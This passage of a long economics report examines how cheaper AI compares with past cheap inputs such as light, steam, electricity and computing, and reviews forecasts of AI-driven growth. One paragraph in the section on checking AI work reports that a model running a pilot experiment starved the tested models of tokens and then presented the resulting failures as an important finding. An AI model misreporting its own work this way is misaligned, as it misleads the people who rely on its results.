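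His most important result for the economy is that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Some of the extra tokens presumably produced better answers, so buyers may still have gained. But a firm's bill for getting a job done has fallen by far less than a factor of 13.

### What the models can do, and who checks it

Late-2026 models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also become good at long strategy games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took six months to go from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty. Software and games both give clear results, since a program passes or fails its tests and a player wins or loses.

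The same generation of models does worse at ordinary office work. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (also reported by Mantell and Stewart). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

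Only a careful reader would catch some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch tested newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models in the test met the employee standard.

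In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that someone can verify and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. Epoch found a similar gap, with models doing better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. But its results come from 11 tasks at one small organisation that studies AI, so they are thin evidence about offices in general.

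Larger tests of paid work have a different weakness. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found that the tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would therefore show that a model is useful, but not that it could do a whole job.

Checking matters because it adds a cost that cheaper tokens do not reduce. If a person has to redo every draft that fails, then

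cost of acceptable work = cost of AI + cost of checking + share of drafts that fail × cost of a person doing the work

Suppose a report takes an analyst eight hours at $50 an hour, or $400. An AI can draft it for $10, and the analyst takes an hour to check the draft. If half the drafts fail and the analyst has to write those reports from scratch, the average cost is $10 for the draft, $50 for checking and $200 for rewriting, or $260. Making the AI 13 times cheaper would cut that total by less than 4 percent. Reducing the share of failed drafts from a half to a tenth would instead cut it to $100, half of which is checking. If more than 85 percent of the $10 drafts fail, using the AI costs the firm more than having the analyst write every report.

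In practice people can repair a draft instead of starting again, but that is not always quicker. Epoch AI reports that when its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job early in 2026, an AI-written article had so many problems with style and accuracy that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

The formula also implies that progress can look slow and then speed up. Once a model gets a task right nearly every time, people may stop checking each result, and two of the three costs almost disappear. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect a much larger economic effect as more tasks reach this point. That seems right, though an employer would have to do a lot of checking to find out that the model had become reliable.

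### A rough estimate of AI's contribution to growth

The cost-share rule from the first section requires AI's share of the economy, which should be measured by what customers pay for AI. What AI companies spend on computing gives an idea of the scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, or about 0.125 percent of a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

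That figure is a poor stand-in for revenue. It includes the cost of training future models and of serving customers abroad, and it leaves out salaries, profits and every other AI company. Total spending by American customers could plausibly be one to four times as large, or 0.125 to 0.5 percent of GDP, though the upper end is a guess. Multiplying these shares by the yearly fall in the logarithm of price gives the following contributions to growth, in percentage points a year.

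| Measure of price | Share of 0.125% | Share of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Adjusted for quality | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Fixed test score, 13-fold a year | 0.32 | 1.28 |

If the estimate uses the price of a completed task, which has stopped falling, AI would be adding nothing to growth. With the price measure that gives the highest estimate, AI would already be adding twice as much to growth as the use of computer hardware did in the late 1990s.

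The bottom row is probably too high. Its rate measures how quickly older capabilities get cheaper, but many customers buy newer models that cost more per task. If a firm spends nine-tenths of its AI budget on the newest models, the fastest price falls apply to only the remaining tenth. The rate also includes any price cuts that come from subsidies or lower profit margins, which move money from sellers to buyers without making the economy more productive.

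But the rule can also miss most of the gain. Suppose a firm pays $1 for an AI to do a task that used to cost $50 in wages. The firm saves $49, but the AI's share of spending reflects only the $1. The rule would give the right answer only if a price index had tracked the task from when a machine could first do it for $50, and no index does that. Free services and hidden investment in reorganising work, which complicated the measurement of earlier technologies, could also make the estimate too low.

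AI's share is also changing fast. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's spending on AI coding has soared. So far, spending has risen while the price of a given test score has collapsed, as happened with light and steam power in their early decades. But spending on light later fell to almost nothing as a share of income, so spending on AI may not keep rising.

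Productivity statistics can't settle the matter yet. Hong and colleagues describe a "productivity paradox" in which AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores, though this is an impression, not a measurement. A contribution of a tenth or even a third of a percentage point would be very hard to detect in a year or two of data that statisticians will keep revising.

The official method of tracking the price of the same model makes AI's contribution harder to trace, but it distorts total GDP mainly when households or foreign customers buy the AI. When a law firm buys AI, an index that misses a fall in price understates the AI company's real output. It also understates how much AI the law firm used, which makes the firm look more productive than it was. These two errors roughly cancel in total GDP.

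### Chips, memory, power and reviewers

Machine cognition has become cheap per unit, while the chips that produce it have become scarce. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Memory chips are also in short supply, partly because of AI orders, so phone buyers are paying some of the cost of AI. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

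Electricity supply may be harder to expand quickly. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025, and says that delays in connecting them to the grid are holding back growth (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Doubling in five years means growing by about 15 percent a year. To increase their computing several times faster than that, AI companies will need chips that do much more with each unit of power, or a larger share of data centres' electricity.

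Money could also run short. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is growing faster than the cash their businesses bring in, and that most have borrowed or raised outside money, or are considering it. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* calculates that spending on training would exceed world output by 2040 if it kept growing at its recent pace. Investors will stop well before then unless AI raises growth enough to pay them back.

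A shortage of chips or power would mostly slow the fall in prices, but a shortage of people who can judge the work limits how much of the output anyone can use. An editor who can check eight reports a day will still check eight when drafts cost nothing. AI can help with the checking, and in mathematics a computer can do nearly all of it. In other fields, a second model may make the same mistakes as the first, and somebody still has to find out how often that happens.

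## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Machine cognition is getting cheaper faster than any of the six earlier inputs did, at least as measured by test scores, but it still accounts for a smaller share of spending than most of them did at their peak. The yearly rates in the table are averages over the whole period. Delays are measured from the first practical version of the technology to the period when it added most to growth, and contributions to growth are for that period.

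| Case | Fall in price | Fall per year | Peak cost share | How demand responded | Years to peak effect | Points added to yearly growth at peak | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, Britain, 1800–2000 | 3,200-fold | 4% | about 2% of income | Elastic before 1900, inelastic after | 50–100, from gaslight | 0.1 | People had enough light |
| Steam power, Britain, 1760–1910 | 12-fold | 1.6% | 1.9% of GDP | Spending share still rising in 1910 | 80–140, from Watt's engine | 0.14 | Cheap water power, few industries that used steam |
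| Railways, Britain and US | 37-fold against wagons, none against boats | one-time | no figure | Most freight moved to rail | 20–40 | 0.26 (Britain) | Wagons, terminals, land |
| Factory electricity, US, 1899–1929 | 5-fold | 5% | 0.5–3% of factory costs, for all energy | From a tenth to four-fifths of factory power | 40 | 0.3–1.0 | Old factories, reach of cheap power |
| Computing, 1950–2006 | 300 billion-fold | 38% | 4.3% of US business income, for all IT | Share rose until about 2000, then fell | 50 | 1.4, for all IT | Software, skills, organisation |
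| Gene sequencing, 2001–22 | 170,000-fold | 44% | well under 0.1% of GDP | Use rose enormously | none visible yet | not measured | Clinical trials, poor tests of drugs |
| AI, since 2023 | 13-fold a year for a fixed test score, recently none per finished task | 92% or 0% | 0.1–0.5% of US GDP so far | Spending rising fast | unknown | 0–1.3 | Checking, chips, electricity |

### Large price falls, similar gains

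The size of a price fall is a poor predictor of the economic gain. Steam power became 12 times cheaper, light 3,200 times cheaper, and computing more than 100,000 times cheaper between 1974 and 1999, yet each added only about 9 to 12 percent to output or incomes. The three estimates use somewhat different methods, but no plausible correction for those differences would make the gains proportional to the price falls.

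The cost-share rule explains most of this. The gain depends on the logarithm of the fall in cost (about 2.5 for steam, 8 for light and 12 for computing) multiplied by the technology's share of spending, which never rose far above 4 percent. Speed also matters. The 9 percent gain from hardware took 25 years, while the 12 percent gain from light took two centuries.

Spending on both light and computing rose as a share of the economy while new users were adopting them, then fell. Only these two cases show the full pattern, because steam's share was still rising in 1910, when the data end, and nobody has a comparable series for railways or factory electricity. The two shares also peaked after very different falls in price. Light's share peaked between 1850 and 1900, when light was between 3 and 32 times cheaper than in 1800, while computing's peaked around 2000, when computing was about 7 billion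 times cheaper than in 1950. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the price alone when spending on AI will stop rising as a share of the economy.

### How long the delays were

Steam, electricity and computing all took decades to have their main effect on growth. An IMF article (2025) attributes this partly to the reorganisation each one required. Firms had to move workers into factories to use steam, rebuild production lines to use electricity, and change how they ran their administration to use computers. The economic historian Paul David called the shift to electric factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" (quoted in Rinehart 2026).

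Railways are the exception. They made their largest contribution to British growth within about 40 years of the first main lines, perhaps because a farmer or mill owner could send goods by train without changing much else.

Whether the delays are getting shorter depends on the starting dates chosen. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the lag as substantial for steam and electricity but not for information technology. The surge of the late 1990s came about 25 years after the microprocessor of 1971, a shorter delay than electricity's 40 years, but about 50 years after the first electronic computers. For AI, a delay of 25 to 50 years, counted from either the neural networks of 2012 or ChatGPT in 2022, would put the peak anywhere from 2037 to 2072. Past delays therefore suggest that AI's effects will take time, but can't be used to predict when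 they will peak.

### Old uses and new ones

More of the gains came from doing new things than from doing old things at a lower price. Steam added almost nothing to growth when it was mainly replacing water wheels. Electric motors helped most where managers rearranged their factories. Railways opened up distant prairie, and cheap sequencing let biologists compare thousands of patients.

Light fits this pattern least. People used it for more hours and in more places, but the product stayed the same, and its contribution shrank once they had enough light. If that is typical of inputs that run out of new uses, growth should slow as each technology matures.

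### Why growth did not slow

*Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 percent since. If the earlier rate had continued, output per hour would have been about 13 percent higher by 2025 than it was, a gain as large as the one two centuries of cheaper light added to British incomes. ITIF favors the explanation that general-purpose technologies come in long waves, and that growth slows when one technology is exhausted before the next is good enough. The theory fits the slow years before the surges of the 1920s and the late 1990s, but there have been so few waves that almost any theory of them would fit.

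Growth has also sped up permanently at least once. British output per worker grew almost three times as fast from 1831 to 1873 as in the previous fifty years. The steady 2 percent comes from American data that start in 1870, after most of that change was over.

Still, income per person in the United States has stayed close to its trend for 150 years, even though the technologies were very different. One reason is that new inputs arrived as old ones became less important. Another is that countries kept adding researchers, which offset the falling productivity of each one. Neither reason explains how growth can be so even when many machines are improving rapidly.

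Jones and Tonetti offer an explanation based on tasks. When machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap, and because the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one, their share of spending falls. Further improvement then matters less. When machines take over another task, their share of spending rises again. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that these two effects can balance and produce steady growth. The American data roughly fit that pattern. Capital's share of private business income was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023.

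The theory doesn't guarantee that the forces balance, though. They have balanced for as long as machines have taken over tasks at a fairly constant pace.

### Measuring the spread of machines

Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate starts from a result that sounds wrong at first. The moment when a machine replaces a worker adds nothing to productivity. A firm switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker, so at that point the cost of the task is the same either way. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines. In symbols,

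TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline is how fast workers get better at their tasks, plus growth from other sources, such as better products. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 0.35. If Jones and Tonetti can find the baseline, they can work out how much faster machines improve than workers.

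They get the baseline from output per worker. As machines take over tasks, workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Each of those tasks then gets more labour, which strengthens the weak links and raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. Removing this effect gives

baseline ≤ growth of labour productivity − automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

Labour productivity, defined here as output per worker adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. The automation rate, the fraction of workers' remaining tasks that machines take over each year, is estimated at 1.7 percent. With σ at 0.3, the baseline is at most 2.3 − 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about −0.1 percent a year. Almost all TFP growth must then come from machines, and the gap between machines and workers is at least 1.3 ÷ 0.35, which is 3.6 percentage points a year when calculated from unrounded figures. In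 the five industries studied separately, the gap is at least 3.2 points.

These are bounds because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Tasks that people do slowly take a lot of labour, so they should be among the first to be automated. The assumption seems reasonable on average, but Jones and Tonetti have not tested it.

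The same formula gives the growth that would have been lost if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the case described in the first section. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero by 2023, so later improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth. TFP growth would have lost 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points, or 87 percent before rounding.

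That is an accounting exercise. If machines had been unable to take on new tasks, inventors would presumably have worked harder on helping people do the old ones. The effect is also smaller in farming, where freezing tasks in 1950 removes 28 percent of TFP growth, and in the computer industry, where productivity grew fastest of all and freezing tasks in 1987 removes only 20 percent.

### How much depends on a language model

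The automation rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate it because they decided that hiring research assistants to study each industry's history would take too long. For each sector, they asked for a list of 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked what fraction of each task was done by machines in years roughly a decade apart, and averaged the answers with equal weights. For private business overall, the estimated automated share rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

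The results for private business change as follows when Jones and Tonetti vary σ or halve the automation rate.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, at most (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over workers, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing tasks in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

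A lower σ weakens the result without overturning it. But a σ of 0.5 has the strange implication that workers and all other sources of growth together would have had to get worse by almost 1 percent a year. Halving the automation rate nearly eliminates the result. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case, but if machines improve only 0.1 points faster than workers, freezing the tasks could remove at most about 3 percent of TFP growth.

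ChatGPT could make an error of that size without making an absurd mistake. If machines did a third of tasks in 1950, halving the rate gives 64 percent in 2023 instead of 81. It is hard to know which figure is right. The answer depends on how finely the list divides the work, because ten small steps on an assembly line count ten times as much as one entry for management. The published instructions for the car industry even tell the model to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. A language model may also produce a smoother history than the real one, which matters when the aim is to explain steady growth.

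Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers could change, which they have. Their slides from the same month, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), set σ at 0.5, which gave the 134 percent figure, or 45 percent with the automation rate halved. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, says that automation accounts for around half of past growth. The March version has 87 percent. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes a σ of 0.2 to the paper. With the March data, that value would put machines' lead at about 2.9 points, just under the "at least 3" in the abstract.

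The general idea still seems right. The history of the tractor supports it, since better engines did little for corn and cotton farmers until tractors could cultivate between the rows. But the "87 percent" figure should count for very little in an argument about AI.

### What the sample leaves out

Historians write about steam, railways and electricity because they succeeded, so a fair test of forecasts would also include price collapses that people expected but that never happened. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant nuclear fission or fusion. Fission reactors came into wide use and their fuel was cheap, but the cost of building them in the United States rose several-fold between the late 1960s and the 1980s.

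Even free reactors would not have made electricity free, because households also pay for the wires. If generation makes up half of a household's bill, free generation only halves the bill. People could likewise mistake a cheaper input for a cheaper service with AI, where tokens have become far cheaper but finished tasks have not. Leaving out failures like nuclear power makes it look as if promising inputs reliably become cheap, but it does not obviously bias estimates of what happens after the price of a service collapses.

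The cases also overlap, and there may be only three independent ones, built on steam, electricity and computing. Early railways ran on steam, the same power stations supplied electric light and factories, and DNA sequencing needs computers to assemble the fragments the machines read. AI runs on chips whose development was funded by earlier demand for computing. In addition, nearly all the growth estimates come from Britain or the United States.

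A rough calculation shows how little we can conclude from so few cases. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2). If none of six inputs permanently raised the growth rate, the chance that the next one will is one in eight. If we instead count only three cases and credit steam with the British acceleration, the chance is two in five. Both estimates assume that AI belongs in the same category as the earlier inputs, which is the point in dispute.

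No earlier input could do most kinds of work. Light did no work that people were paid for, farm horses ate crops worth about 3 percent of output, and computers at first replaced clerks who did sums. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, concludes that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies gradually, but argues that AI could be revolutionary if it ultimately replaces human labour. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In every past case, a great deal of human work fitted that description.

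All past machines together are a closer precedent for cheap machine cognition than any one of them. If ChatGPT's figures are roughly right, machines took over most of the tasks that American workers still did in 1950, and growth did not accelerate. But this took more than 70 years. Bayesian Investor also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. People still did about a fifth of the tasks at the end of that period, and there are no data on how an economy grows when people do almost none.

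## Forecasts of economic growth from AI, tested against the record

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade. In July 2026 the blog Bayesian Investor predicted economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The two forecasters differ mainly in how much human work they expect AI to take over, and how soon.

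### AI as one more cheap input

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses the cost-share rule from the first section. He started from an estimate that AI could do or speed up about 20 percent of American work, measured by wages. Another estimate suggested that using AI would be profitable for only 23 percent of that work within ten years, which left 4.6 percent. In early experiments AI had cut labour costs by an average of 27 percent, or about 14 percent of the whole cost of a task once he allowed for capital. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is the product:

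0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

That is about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Cheaper light added slightly more than that in its best half-century.

The calculation is now mainly of historical interest because it relies on experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier. In the earlier example of an analyst's report, reducing the share of AI drafts that fail from half to a tenth raises the savings from 35 to 75 percent of the cost. Better models also make AI profitable for more kinds of work.

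Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* They kept Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence differently, and their middle estimate was about 0.7 points a year, ten times his. Multiplying three uncertain numbers can easily produce a gap this large. If each of Acemoglu's numbers is too low by a factor of 2.2, his result is too low by a factor of more than ten. Aghion and Bunel also estimated a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year if AI matched the productivity waves that followed electricity and computers.

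Those figures are close to the record, in which electricity added 0.3 to 1.0 points a year at its peak and information technology (IT) 1.4. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an early 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, forecasts well above that record, with an extra 3 to 9 points a year in the near future, probably toward the lower end. It also predicts that most workers will manage teams of AI agents rather than lose their jobs, partly because someone has to be liable for the work.

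A gain of 3 points a year would be about twice the highest in the record, but AI could affect a much larger share of the economy than earlier inputs did. IT never received more than about 4.3 percent of American business income, while cognitive labour receives about a third of GDP. As the first section showed, free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. Free cognitive labour would raise it by 19 percent at a σ of 0.3, or by 78 percent if the displaced workers moved into other tasks without loss. (Jones and Tonetti print 18 percent instead of 19 in their March 2026 draft, apparently a rounding slip.)

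Spread over twenty years, a gain of 19 percent adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, and a gain of 78 percent adds about 2.9. The lower figure would resemble the effect of electricity. The higher one would be unprecedented, though still far from explosive growth, and it depends on workers such as accountants becoming good electricians and nurses within twenty years.

### Two simulated futures

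Jones and Tonetti also simulate machines taking over more and more tasks. In their model, firms spend a fixed share of output on research. The resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve workers. Firms switch each task to machines when that becomes cheaper. Output then rises, which pays for more research. With σ at 0.3, the tasks that people still do hold output back at every step.

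The first scenario extends the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. The projections have changed with each version of the work.

| Version | Past patterns: income above trend in 2040 | Past patterns: income above trend in 2060 | Computing everywhere: growth in 2030 | Computing everywhere: growth in 2040 |
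|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | 4% | 19% | – | – |
| March 2026 draft | 3% | 13% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 slides | 4% | 15% | 7.3% | 13.0% |

The trend is growth of 2 percent a year, which already includes the effect of past automation. These gains therefore measure how much growth speeds up, not AI's whole contribution. In the March draft, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075 if past patterns continue.

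In the March draft's model, income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines everywhere improve as they did in computing, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the result means only that the model's growth rate rises without limit until something outside the model stops it.

The fast scenario has already proved wrong about its first few years. It starts in 2020, with growth of 4.2 percent in the March draft and 4.7 percent in Jones's May slides. By 2026 that would have made Americans roughly 15 to 20 percent richer than the old trend implies, and nothing like that happened. Jones and Tonetti present the scenario as an extreme case rather than a prediction, and its start date could be moved. If the break began in 2026, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

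Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities. If people always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume workers improve. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. If past patterns continue, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell from the next few decades of data which one we are on.

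For the middle path, the outcome depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself, which they call Φ:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of workers + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

With past patterns, machines take over 1.7 percent of workers' remaining tasks each year, so Φ is roughly (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. The full model gives 0.95, compared with 2.06 for the computing scenario. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

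long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

If the population grows by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. Even the cautious scenario ends with faster growth than any large economy has had, but only after more than a century.

Small changes in the inputs greatly change that outcome. Raising σ to 0.4 in the approximate formula lifts Φ to 1.1, enough for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate, and halving that rate cuts Φ to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent, below today's rate. The model is much more useful for showing why growth could accelerate slowly than for predicting where the acceleration leads.

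AI's dangers could arrive quickly even if income rises slowly. Jones points out that an economy needs all its weak links to work, so someone who uses AI to break just one, such as the financial system, could do great damage.

### If machines can do all the work

Forecasts of explosive growth start from a different precedent. Over most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth slowly sped up. This feedback ended around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. If AI can do everything a worker does, more output can again lead to more workers, and much faster than families can raise them.

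Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) express the condition for accelerating growth in a form that reduces to

β + r > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when every input that money can buy rises by 1 percent. The term r is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. They take r to be about 0.32, based on work by Bloom and his co-authors on ideas getting harder to find.

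Today firms can build more machines but not more people. Capital receives about 35 percent of income, so β is about 0.35 and the sum is 0.67. Doubling the machines and the research raises output by about 60 percent, which is too little to fund the next doubling as easily as the last. If AI could do all the work, firms could double the workers as well as the machines, and β would be close to 1. Each doubling of inputs would then multiply output by 2.5, so each doubling would come sooner than the one before.

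On this calculation, falling research productivity does not prevent explosive growth, because an r of 0.32 already includes the decline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises this decline as an objection, citing the finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Growth would still be harder to sustain than the 13-year figure suggests, because research gets harder as knowledge advances rather than as time passes. If productivity rose ten times faster, research productivity would halve about every 16 months.

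Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument needs no new ideas at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, an economy can grow fast just by building more of them. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

One estimate, based on 2023 chip prices and a best guess about how much computing a human brain does, is that chips to match one brain would cost $15,000. Investing 20 percent of output would then be enough for the forecast growth, and many countries already invest that much. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Chips have become cheaper since 2023, which lowers the cost. However, the estimate leaves out robots and assumes that demand for billions of AI workers would not raise chip prices. That assumption looks doubtful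 given the shortage of AI chips in 2026.

A richer economy also needs people who want what it produces. When a population doubles, the added people buy the same kinds of goods as everyone else, but when output doubles without more people, the average person has to consume twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the average person could consume far more by living as the richest people do now. That seems right for housing and travel, but people in rich countries stopped wanting much more light, and nobody knows for how many other goods demand would level off in the same way.

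### How likely is explosive growth?

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson's 2021 study tentatively gave a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if people develop sufficiently advanced AI. In 2023, they put the odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100 at "about even". The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because only the first assumes advanced AI. If the chance of both is about half, the chance of explosive growth given widespread automation must be at least that high.

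Erdil and Besiroglu judge that almost all the objections they review are "unlikely" to block explosive growth individually. If six independent objections each had a 10 percent chance of blocking it, the chance that at least one would do so would still be 47 percent. But several of the objections they review depend on the same quantity, σ, so these are more likely to succeed or fail together, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge.

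One objection is that governments will restrict AI. Britain once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep other countries from using its new industrial machines. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s on, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that people tend to evade rules that restrict a very valuable technology. But the British bans weren't meant to slow the machines' use at home. Rules that require a doctor or lawyer to approve an AI's work may be easier to enforce, because hospitals and courts are easy to inspect.

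Land and energy could also run short. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the solar energy reaching the Earth is about a thousand times the energy people use, and that towns and cities cover less than 2 percent of habitable land. Output could therefore grow perhaps 100-fold even if land and energy were used no more efficiently. At 30 percent a year that would take less than 18 years, so explosive growth could occur before these limits ended it.

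How fast people can build is a more immediate problem. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy has grown by about 10 percent a year for long periods and 15 percent in its best years, and they think AI could plausibly help double the higher rate. The cases in this report are less encouraging for heavy equipment. British steam power grew by only about 7 percent a year between 1850 and 1870. The quantity of American computer hardware grew by 36 percent a year in the late 1990s, but mostly because each machine got better.

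Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates economic growth from AI. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Adjustment costs make it expensive to expand too quickly. Users choose the assumptions, so the model gives a growth path for each set rather than a probability of explosive growth.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) shows that growth can explode even if automation is slow. In its model, data make machines better at tasks they already do and let them take on new ones. If the economy moves toward full automation, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time and fell to 10 percent after 20 years, it would take another 180 years to reach 1 percent. Output still explodes once firms can keep adding capital, but wages stagnate.

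### Does σ decide the matter?

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.5 in their main example. If machines make 90 percent of tasks free and all the workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises 100-fold at a σ of 0.5 and 27-fold at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's formula, which leaves the displaced workers idle, gives increases of 10-fold and 2.7-fold. The assumption about where workers go therefore affects the result more than the choice between these two values of σ.

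Both sides rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 and apply them to substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits, for the sound reason given in the first section. The historical cases also suggest that σ is below 1 once a technology has matured, but we can't use them to distinguish 0.3 from 0.5.

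The share of tasks that machines can do matters even more. At a σ of 0.3, with workers free to move, raising that share from 90 to 99 percent increases output another 27-fold. Automating the last tasks raises output the most, so a steady pace of automation produces slow growth first and very fast growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu use this to argue that even a gradual transition would end in explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's model works the same way, and the two pairs disagree mostly about how long the slow growth lasts.

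Whether a big gain counts as explosive also depends on how fast it happens. A 27-fold rise in output averages more than 30 percent a year only if it takes less than about 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth might not happen if AI systems are so unreliable that people must keep doing a quarter of all tasks, and σ is about a third. Output would then rise 8-fold, and growth would exceed 30 percent a year only if that rise happened within eight years.

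### Will some essential work always need people?

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably keep doing several jobs for decades, such as comforting an elderly patient with dementia, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that economic growth requires.

Predictions that a job will soon disappear have a poor record when AI can do only part of the job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. Jones notes in his May slides that ten years later there are more radiologists and their pay is higher. Reading scans is only part of their work, and when it gets faster, the rest becomes more valuable. Jones expects drivers to fare worse, because a driverless car takes over nearly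 all of the job.

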